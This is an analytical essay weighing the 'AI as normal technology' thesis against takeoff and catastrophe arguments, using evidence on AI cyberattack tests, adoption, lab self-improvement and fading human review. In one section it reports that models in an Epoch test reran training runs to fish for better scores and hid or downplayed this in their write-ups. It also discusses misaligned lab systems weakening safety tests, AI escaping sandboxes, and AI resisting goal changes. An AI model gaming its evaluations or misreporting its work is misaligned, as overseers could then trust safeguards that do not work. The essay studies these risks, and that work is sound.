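The speed of the change also matters. By April 2026, a model had for the first time completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. Eight months later, two models could beat a hardened one every time. OpenAI now puts both models in the "Critical" category of its safety framework, and AISI says its results support that rating. According to OpenAI, one way a model can qualify is by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

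This weakens one part of the case for control. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, which people can withhold. The models in this test started with a connection to the network and took control of the research systems without being given it. AISI had told them to, so the test doesn't show whether a model would try this unprompted. But withholding access from a misaligned system only works if the system can't take that access, and for many ordinary networks that is no longer a safe assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that they never meant to rely on access limits alone. They also list monitoring and automatic shut-offs, and no one was monitoring Zero Energy.

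### Attacks in the real world

Criminals have not waited for the newest models. On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, affecting organizations in several sectors. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers combined automated hacking software, originally written for testing defenses, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. One such program was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October. The rise came quickly, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). When the NCSC released its annual review three weeks before the warning, experts had not yet seen attacks increase in step with the number of newly found software flaws.

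Martin reports that the NCSC thinks ordinary good security would have stopped almost all of the attacks it knows about. None of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new, and AI gave them no ability that a typical attacker would otherwise have lacked. It made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. It also made the attacks noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the agency warns that future versions of the software may be stealthier.

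That supports Kapoor and Narayanan, who have long argued that ordinary defenses work. But best practice also spreads slowly through organizations. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed the growing danger on weaknesses that organizations had tolerated "for far too long". A cautious hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI avoids ten years of its own AI's mistakes, but if it also takes ten years to fix its passwords, it is open to attack by other people's AI that whole time.

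Defenders also benefit from AI. Horne said that major technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But a fix is useful only once it reaches the user. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which a freely downloadable model produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Fixes for the flaws existed but had not yet reached users.

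David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because nobody can yet rely on autonomous defense. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* also starts from the premise that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little when an AI agent crashes someone else's computers, while a hospital running an agent on its own network could harm patients if the agent crashes its systems.

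None of the misuse in this evidence comes close to being irreversible. Companies restore their data, change their passwords and carry on, sometimes at great expense. Each new capability that can be misused this way sets a deadline for defenders to be ready, but those who miss it can still catch up. They could not catch up after a misuse that nobody could recover from, such as an engineered pandemic. The obstacles that matter there are the materials, equipment and skill an attacker needs.

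### Systems that only their makers use

An AI laboratory faces almost none of the usual obstacles to adoption, so it can adopt a new system in an afternoon, while a hospital might take ten years. Its staff built the system and know how to use it. They don't need a finished product, a contract or a regulator's approval, and much of their work is writing and testing software, which models do well.

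The work is also unusually consequential, because a laboratory's system may help write the code that trains the next model or run the tests meant to catch that model misbehaving. Before any customer had used it, a misaligned system could pass its faults on to its successor or weaken those tests. Narayanan and Kapoor expect unsafe systems to fail in small jobs before anyone trusts them with large ones. But in a laboratory, the small and large jobs may be only a few weeks apart and look much the same, since both consist of editing code.

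The most capable systems exist in the laboratory before they are released. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Astra had no public users at the time, but OpenAI already had to consider what would happen if the model got out, if somebody stole it, or if it misbehaved on the company's own network.

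Outsiders also find it hard to see what goes on there. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. That is an understandable commercial decision, but it means the public learns METR's conclusions without most of the reasons for them.

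### How self-improvement works without customers

Recursive self-improvement makes this kind of danger more pressing because it could raise capability quickly even if only the lab developing the models uses them. A model that helps researchers work faster lets them finish a better model sooner, which speeds up their work further. Outside customers contribute only indirectly, by helping to pay for the computers.

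The loop speeds up only if research speed grows faster than the amount of work each new generation of models requires. Suppose a generation takes 12 months to develop, and each one makes research 1.5 times as fast. If every generation needs the same amount of work, the next ones take 8 months, then about 5, then about 3.5, and the whole endless series would fit into 36 months. No real process could go on like that indefinitely, but it could go a long way before something stopped it. If each generation instead needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the two effects cancel and every generation takes 12 months.

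Tasks that AI can't speed up also limit how fast the loop can run. In a hypothetical 100-day research project, people spend 60 days writing code and analyzing results and 40 days waiting for training runs to finish. If AI did the 60 days of work instantly, the project would still take 40 days. That is 2.5 times as fast, and even a perfect programmer couldn't make it faster without shortening the training runs.

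### How much AI research AI can do

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built what it calls an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI says people still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue and whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

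In a November 18 sequel with the same main title, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

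METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring the loop itself. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. They found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The twofold estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories.

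Some people think Anthropic has passed one of its own thresholds. Its safety policy defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In its filing to sell shares, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic has already crossed it, and that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, implies superintelligence within a year. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic. That assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

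After METR's assessment, the *AI 2027* forecasters all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all the humans than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Before the assessment, Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

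Results on open-ended research look much less impressive. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether a model could make a discovery comparable to a human one. For comparison, Epoch chose a recent human-invented technique in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the technique, 3,000 hours each on AI chips without internet access, and asked them to invent a training method that improved on a strong existing one. Fable 5 failed to do so. On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but it made training much slower and owed part of its score to luck. After allowing for both, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%.

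Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the technique in their training data but still fell short of the original result. So the technique is hard to carry out as well as to think of. The rejected AI-written papers that Kapoor and colleagues reported came from a similar test, which Kirgis and colleagues published in July 2026. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results.

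These findings conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's figure concerns tasks lasting a few hours that people chose and set, whereas Epoch's agents had to choose the idea, test it and decide when to give up. A laboratory can double its pace with assistants that are very poor at such open-ended work, as long as people do that part. The tests of open-ended research are evidence against full automation today, but they don't show that the loop has yet to start. They also go out of date quickly. Epoch tested models that OpenAI and Anthropic had replaced before the results came out, and Owen and Bye themselves call progress "exceptionally fast".

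In Epoch's test, both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their transcripts show that both recognized this would inflate the results, and Fable 5's notes describe the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye can't tell how far this was intentional cheating and how far it was confusion. Either way, they had to check everything by hand. A laboratory that used such agents for safety research and checked less carefully could come to believe in a safeguard that doesn't work, even if no outsider had touched the system.

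### Where outside limits hold

Narayanan and Kapoor's reply to all this is that a self-improving system would still run into obstacles outside itself.

Many of AI's effects do depend on slow physical steps. A model can propose a new drug in a morning, but patients still have to take it for months before anybody knows whether it is safe. Kapoor and colleagues use this example and add that the next step should be to ask whether testing could go faster. Power stations take years to build, and somebody planning a biological attack still needs equipment and practice. Chip supply and the length of training runs also limit how quickly AI labs can use AI to build better AI, so agents' success rates on small tasks overstate the speed-up in research as a whole.

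The argument from gradual spread is weaker wherever software alone can cause harm. In AISI's test, the model got past the external defenses of a network that professionals had hardened, at a cost of $168. The internet already connects capable systems to banks, factories and hospitals, and an attacker doesn't stop to get permission, which is the slow part of adoption.

The argument from gradual spread is weaker still where the limit is a human decision. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on the power of AI "are (and should be) external to those systems". The words "and should be" matter because some of these limits exist only if people choose to impose them. A clinical trial takes time whatever anyone wants, but a rule that no AI may change its own monitoring code exists only if a laboratory writes and enforces it, despite pressure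 from competitors who don't. Such rules can protect people very well, but they have to be in place before the system that would test them, so they have their own deadline.

Even an obstacle that nobody can remove may only delay when self-improving AI reaches a given level of capability. If the need for chips and training runs limits AI progress to twice its previous pace, four years of expected progress will take two, and alignment researchers will lose two years unless AI speeds up their work as well.

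### Which dangers wait for diffusion

Slow institutions delay some of these dangers, do nothing about others and make digital attacks worse.

| Type of danger | Does diffusion gate it? | What follows for a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions rely on flawed or misaligned AI | Yes. Harm grows as each sector adopts. | No single date. Each sector has its own, provided people can still reverse their reliance on AI. |
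| Many individuals rely on chatbots | Only partly. People adopt much faster than institutions. | No single date, but little warning. |
| One user carries out a digital attack | No. Slow diffusion mostly holds back the defense. | A new deadline for defenders with each capability. Late defenders can usually recover. |
| One user carries out a biological attack | No. Materials, equipment and skill gate it. | Safeguards on those steps must come before models can help an attacker past them. The worst case allows no second try. |
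| One laboratory runs a misaligned system | No. The maker is the only user it needs. | Alignment must be ready before the laboratory runs a system that its controls can't contain, if such a system could do irrecoverable harm. |
| AI speeds up AI research inside a laboratory | No. Chips, experiments and human judgment limit the pace. | Any deadline set by a capability level comes sooner. |

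## How fast AI is spreading, and into what

Premise 2 of the reply is that consequential use of AI spreads slowly, because institutions delay handing AI the decisions where an error could do great damage. Estimates of how widely AI is used in American workplaces range from about 6% to 78%, mostly because they measure different things.

Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot subscription for all its staff, so everyone has access to AI. Half of them use it, for an average of two hours in a 40-hour week, so it assists with 2.5% of the hospital's work hours. Someone checks everything it writes before acting on it, so the hospital has given it no authority to make decisions that take effect unchecked. The hospital could truthfully report its adoption of AI as 100%, 50%, 2.5% or zero. Premise 2 is about the last figure, which measures authority, but nearly all the published statistics measure access,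 use and hours.

### Access, use and hours

A US survey from August 2024 showed a similar gap. It made headlines for finding that 40% of adults used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that most of them used it infrequently, so it was used for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

The economists who ran that survey, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, have kept repeating it, and their results appear on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026) shows that 61.8% of working-age adults used generative AI for some purpose in the second quarter of 2026. In the same quarter, 45.2% of employed adults used it for their jobs, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for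 Work* (2026). The figures for hours in FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* are still far lower.

| Measure, United States | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI at all | 44.6% | 61.8% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which it assisted | about 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours it saved, by workers' own estimates | about 1.6% | 2.2% |

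The 2024 column is somewhat higher than the figures that made headlines, so the starting point is uncertain. Dividing assisted hours by weekly users gives a rough idea of how much each person uses AI. AI helped a typical weekly user with about 15% of their work hours in 2024 and about 16% in 2026, so most of the growth in assisted hours came from new users.

Surveys of businesses vary even more. The Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of US firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then broadened the question from producing goods and services to any business function, and the figure rose to about 18%. By early October 2026 it was 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's chart of the Census data. Willison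 (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, gives a running average of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees.

The overall Census figure is low partly because it counts every firm equally, and about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). Allen also cites a November 2025 survey of executives in which 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI, and treats this as an upper bound on access. In a Gallup poll of employees from the second quarter of 2026, only 47% said their organization had integrated AI tools, up from 41% a quarter earlier, and a fifth did not know (Kemp, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*).

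Access to AI has so far changed little in most firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. AI was in use at 69% of firms, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. American figures are also a poor guide to other countries. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) documents large differences in adoption between the US and Europe, and within Europe.

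### Office work and riskier work

Most hours of AI use are outside settings such as operating theaters and control rooms. If they weren't, their slow growth would do little to support premise 2. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they used AI for. Workers used it most for analyzing data, interpreting information and writing, and least for personal services and tasks that involve manual work or dealing directly with people or equipment. Some of the tasks in this second group involve care or safety, where Bick and colleagues suggest liability concerns may limit AI use. They call adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations more than 20% of workers use AI, but there is no task for which more than 70% do.

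The pattern is less clear for whole industries. In November 2025, according to Allen, 63% of workers in finance and 62% in professional services used generative AI for work. In a Gallup survey from about the same time, reported by HR Grapevine (2025), 37% of health care workers used AI at least a few times a year, compared with 76% in technology. Yet Kent Applied shows health care and social assistance businesses slightly above the average for all businesses, with the share using AI rising from 18.1% to 27.6% in eleven months.

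The Census question covers any business function, not just the treatment decisions that would make this a problem for premise 2. A clinic counts as a user if it drafts appointment reminders with a chatbot, and a power company counts whether it uses AI to write its newsletter or to balance its grid. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the Census data, found that 57% of the firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer functions, of which sales was the most common.

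Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have all published studies that sort chats by task, based on what people actually typed. Bick and colleagues compared these studies with each other and with their own survey, and the results matched poorly, with every correlation below 0.4. One reason is that the software sorting the chats has the text but usually not the user's occupation, so a nurse editing a dosage protocol and a student editing an essay can end up in the same category. The software classed more than 15% of OpenAI's chats as editing documents, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations whose official task list includes that.

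### The dispute over speed

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are studying the wrong adopters. A hospital that wanted a sepsis prediction tool had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, connect the tool to its records and train its doctors, whereas a doctor can get a chatbot's opinion by typing a question. The group argues that the most aggressive users will set the pace, and that AI spreads easily because people can consult it much as a lawyer consults a paralegal. It cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI daily or several times a week.

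The group also doubts that hours are the right measure. In April 2025, several news outlets reported that the Trump administration might have used AI to set its tariffs on other countries. The formula made little sense, but four popular models recommended it when people asked how to calculate a tariff policy. The government denied using AI and would not say who had done the calculation. Whether or not the government used AI, an official could get such a formula in a single session, which would add almost nothing to the national total of hours.

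Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deployment is different from diffusion, and that most tasks are mundane even in high-risk professions. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but for tasks that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor consider even this use sensible, because an unreliable system can still help catch errors. They expect malpractice liability and professional codes to discourage recklessness. They also note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but had apparently reached only 200 million a year later.

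The figures of 76% and 12% are hard to compare. "Clinical decisions" could include checking a drug interaction as well as making a diagnosis, and both figures are now old. Neither shows how often doctors changed a treatment because of a chatbot's answer, or how often they would have noticed a wrong answer. Narayanan and Kapoor have the better evidence on whether institutions have formally handed medical decisions to AI. The AI Futures Project is more convincing about informal influence, which can spread through a profession without any institution deciding to allow it.

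One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples shows how quickly use can change. Nearly a year after OpenAI introduced "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose between models automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. This happened because OpenAI changed the default, not because users gradually learned a new habit. A company could do the same with a setting that lets an AI agent act without asking permission.

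### More code than finished software

Software development is the most advanced application of generative AI so far, so it is a good place to see what happens once people use AI heavily. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because someone who seemed not to be using AI at the same time might have been using it privately.

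The gains shrank at each step toward a finished product. Developers who used the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, produced about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but they released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had generally grown, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of them.

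Demirer and colleagues' explanation is that people still have to review the code, combine it and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that having more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A simplified version with one stage shows how strong the effect is. Let *C* be the amount of code and *H* the human effort that turns it into a product, with both starting at 1 and carrying equal weight:

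Output = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If the amount of code triples and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%.

This fits the normal-technology view well, although Demirer and colleagues warn that they could measure quality only indirectly and that their data exclude software that companies build for internal use. The limit also depends on people still doing the later steps, and a company that wants more output can avoid this limit by having AI do the reviewing too.

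### When people stop checking

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their individual output of pull requests (proposed code changes) within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The study compares each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months to account for other causes.

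The company took ten months to reach its target. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate is that AI made developers about 1.46 times as productive by this measure. The company did not assign the tools at random, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The gain was much larger in newer code than in code from before 2022, where it was too small to distinguish from chance. If that holds elsewhere, banks and hospitals that run decades-old software may be slow to benefit.

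Human reviewers could not keep up. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. People also looked less closely at the changes they did review. The share of pull requests with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and in about half of all cases someone approved the change without commenting. Developers did not undo changes more often than before, so there is no sign that quality collapsed. But He and colleagues caution that the rate at which changes pass review means less once review has become more lenient.

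This is one of the few direct measurements of authority passing from people to AI. The shift took less than a year, at a company that was trying to write more code and had no plan to give up oversight. There are signs of the same shift in AI development. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organizations, including many prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. For contributors who operated fleets of AI agents, the human review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The difference between AI-written and other code disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, which suggests that a few very active people account for most of the difference.

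In the wider economy, the closest measure is how many people use AI to automate work. In the Gallup poll that Kemp reports, 52% of employees used AI in their jobs, and 16% of those users, or about 8% of all employees, used it for automation. That automation could be as minor as automating calendar invitations.

### Military use

Armies make some of the most consequential decisions. Rapid spread of military AI would be evidence against premise 2, which includes armies. It would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, because they exclude military AI from their analysis.

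The US-Israeli war on Iran began on February 28, 2026. In November, Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported that Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages about one target every minute and a half, but many people may have been working at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent checking each target. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

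AI's role in that strike is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

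A person working from the same out-of-date intelligence might have approved the same strike, so until the Pentagon publishes its findings, the strike on the school is weak evidence that AI made the decision worse. The speed of the campaign is better evidence about AI adoption. A large, heavily regulated institution used AI to help choose what to bomb without waiting for the kind of reliability that Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals to demand. Unlike a hospital, an army at war may hurry because it fears that the enemy will act first.

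Amodei's point about the final decision also shows why authority is hard to measure. An officer with one minute and only the system's own summary has the same formal authority to overrule a recommendation as an officer with an hour and independent sources, but is much less able to use it. The programmers who approved changes without comment may have been in a similar position, although a mistake in code is usually easier to undo.

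### The measure that matters for catastrophe

Catastrophic risk depends mostly on how much authority AI has in the few places where a mistake could be irreversible. National averages of AI use are almost useless for measuring this. If every grid operator in the US let AI run the control room, the share of work hours in which AI assists would barely change. Conversely, AI could help with half of all office work while people still checked every decision that could do serious damage.

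The surveys partly support premise 2. Most recorded use is still writing, research and analysis, and use is lower in hands-on work, including some that involves care or safety. The surveys don't show how thoroughly people check what AI produces, or whether an organization could still do the work without AI if it had to. They also miss most of what happens in armed forces and AI laboratories, which have strong reasons for secrecy and speed. To test the premise properly, someone would have to count the decisions that AI systems carry out before anyone reviews them, and record how long people have to reverse each one.

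## Whether failures can be repaired as AI improves

Premise 3 of the reply is that people notice failures and repair them before worse ones come. Engineers made boilers and aircraft safer this way, but many boilers exploded and many aircraft crashed in the process. Whether AI developers can do the same depends partly on how suddenly capability rises. If each system is only a little stronger than the last, its failures will probably be only a little worse, and developers will have seen something like them before. But if one system is suddenly far stronger than all the others, its first serious failure could also be the worst.

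### What makes a takeoff continuous

Under a common test that Paul Christiano proposed in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, an AI takeoff is "slow" if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. The world economy now grows at about 3%, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than any world growth on record. Yudkowsky criticized the essay passage by passage in an online exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021).

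Christiano expects a slow takeoff because somebody will build a slightly worse AI before anybody builds an incredibly intelligent one, and the slightly worse one would already change the world almost as much. People would therefore have practice with systems nearly as strong before the strongest arrived. Yudkowsky agrees that a slightly worse version always comes first, but denies that it has most of the effect. An hour before physicists in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, their pile was almost able to sustain one, but it produced hardly any power. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but far less than 10% of the human effect on the environment.

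Christiano answers that the usefulness of AI should rise more smoothly because developers aim for it directly, whereas evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness. Yudkowsky replies that a few genetic changes were enough to produce an animal that can build nuclear plants. He concludes that some designs suddenly become good at many things, and that developers could come across one.

Economic output is also a late signal of AI progress. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily but hardly affect total output until it made up a large part of the economy. Suppose AI produces 1 of every 100 units of output, and AI's output quadruples each year while everything else stays the same. Total output then grows by 3% in the first year, 12% in the second, 42% in the third and 118% in the fourth, even though AI's own growth rate never changes.

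Barnett's definition in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* avoids this problem by comparing each AI project with the projects before it. The definition still allows for large imbalances of power. Rifles improved gradually, yet the countries that could make them had a great advantage over those that couldn't.

Continuous progress can still be fast. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. He is describing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. A smooth takeoff may even be faster than a sharp one. According to *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, AI helps build better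 AI throughout a smooth takeoff, while a sharp takeoff tends to mean that nobody seriously used AI for this until near the end.

### Smooth in effort, abrupt in time

Google DeepMind's safety plan distinguishes smooth progress from slow progress. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps relative to the computing power, research effort and data that go into them. It makes no assumption about how fast capabilities will grow in calendar time. If AI systems did ten years' worth of research in one year, capabilities could jump within that year and still be on trend for the effort spent.

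This assumption lets DeepMind prepare for the next few steps in capability rather than for arbitrarily powerful systems. Shah and colleagues can tolerate some surprises, provided that no model goes from hopeless to reliable at a task in a single step and that surprises are rare enough for developers to deal with each one. Any leap should also be confined to a narrow skill, so that the model's other weaknesses still limit what it can do.

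Shah and colleagues' evidence is fairly good for broad abilities. They cite a study that predicted average scores on wide-ranging tests to within 20 percentage points for models trained with ten times the computing power. Single tasks are less predictable, but they found only a few published cases of a model going from guessing to more than 90% correct. In both of the cases they describe, developers had increased the computing power used for training about tenfold or more.

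The AISI test on a hardened network, published twenty months later, looks more like the kind of surprise Shah and colleagues hoped to avoid, since newer models always succeeded where an older one had always failed. This may be partly because AISI's headline result was pass or fail. Gradual progress can look sudden when measured this way, because a model that completes nine tenths of an attack scores the same as one that gets nowhere. Shah and colleagues discuss this effect, but they concede that people often care about the pass-or-fail result itself. For example, a company cares whether an attacker can take over its network, even if the underlying trend is smooth.

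If AI progress speeds up in calendar time, safety work has to speed up too. DeepMind proposes having AI do more of that work, so that each step in capability still gets a similar amount of thought.

### Learning from the current system

OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive suddenly, and it initially withheld GPT-2, a language model that is weak by today's standards, for fear of misuse. If AGI did arrive suddenly, OpenAI reasons, developers could only practice for that moment by treating today's systems with far more caution than they seem to need. If progress is gradual, they can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. OpenAI therefore argues that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety" and favors releasing systems in steps, which it calls iterative deployment.

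OpenAI cautions that lessons from earlier models or other training methods are useful but not definitive, and says it may limit riskier models to trusted users or controlled settings. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a similar strategy for early AGI. Developers who can't solve alignment may still be able to catch a misaligned model and fix it, much as bumpers keep a bowling ball out of the gutter.

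MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”*, an essay in a series whose authors speak only for themselves, argues that AI progress can be predictable and still too fast to manage. OpenAI expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s, with the transformation beginning within a few years. Five centuries of change would not be easy to live through even if people knew it was coming. The essay suggests that OpenAI may be using "continuous" to mean slow and gradual, which would contradict OpenAI's own forecast.

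The essay also criticizes OpenAI's hope that stronger AI will help align superintelligence. An AI capable enough to solve alignment might also be capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows how far apart those two levels of capability are. If they are close, the AI would itself have to be aligned before it could help.

If AI capabilities rise smoothly, developers can still predict what they need to prepare for, though they may not have time to prepare. For example, DeepMind plans to strengthen the sandboxes that confine its models before the models can copy themselves out, which it can do only if it sees that ability coming.

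### The first critical try

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, divide the development of AI into Before and After. Before, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change its goals. After, it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Developers have to test Before, and the alignment they achieve has to hold After. Yudkowsky restated the point in the discussion under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a critical essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak. He wrote that the gap lies between failures that people can observe and learn from and a failure that "kills the observer". Even if capability increases smoothly across the gap, alignment methods that worked before it still have to work after it.

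The book's online supplement compares this to making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. People could first make him mock dictator of their town to see whether he abuses his power. But Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could throw him out, so his good behavior would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith defines the first critical try more generally, in terms of the first point, if there is one, at which AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He notes that people still learn from failures short of that and sometimes get very hard things right the first time. The first moon landing worked because engineers had practiced in less dangerous conditions that were similar enough to teach them what they needed. A core part of his worry is that AI developers may be unable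 to practice in this way.

Yudkowsky doubts that developers will have good enough methods by the first critical try, because simple and reliable methods tend to come late. For decades, most neural networks used the sigmoid, a fairly complicated function that carried training signals poorly through many layers. Researchers then replaced it with a simpler one that keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In his list for MIRI, Yudkowsky expects developers to still be using the alignment equivalent of sigmoids on the first critical try. He doesn't claim that any of the problems would be impossible to solve with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

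### Whether the argument needs a sudden jump

In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review of the book for Asterisk, Collier argues that the book's case depends on a fast takeoff, which it hardly defends. She thinks that if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, humanity will have "more than one shot at the goal", because researchers can study systems much like the dangerous ones. She notes that Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but that it has spent plenty of time there. After reading an earlier version of the review, Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff, but she disagrees.

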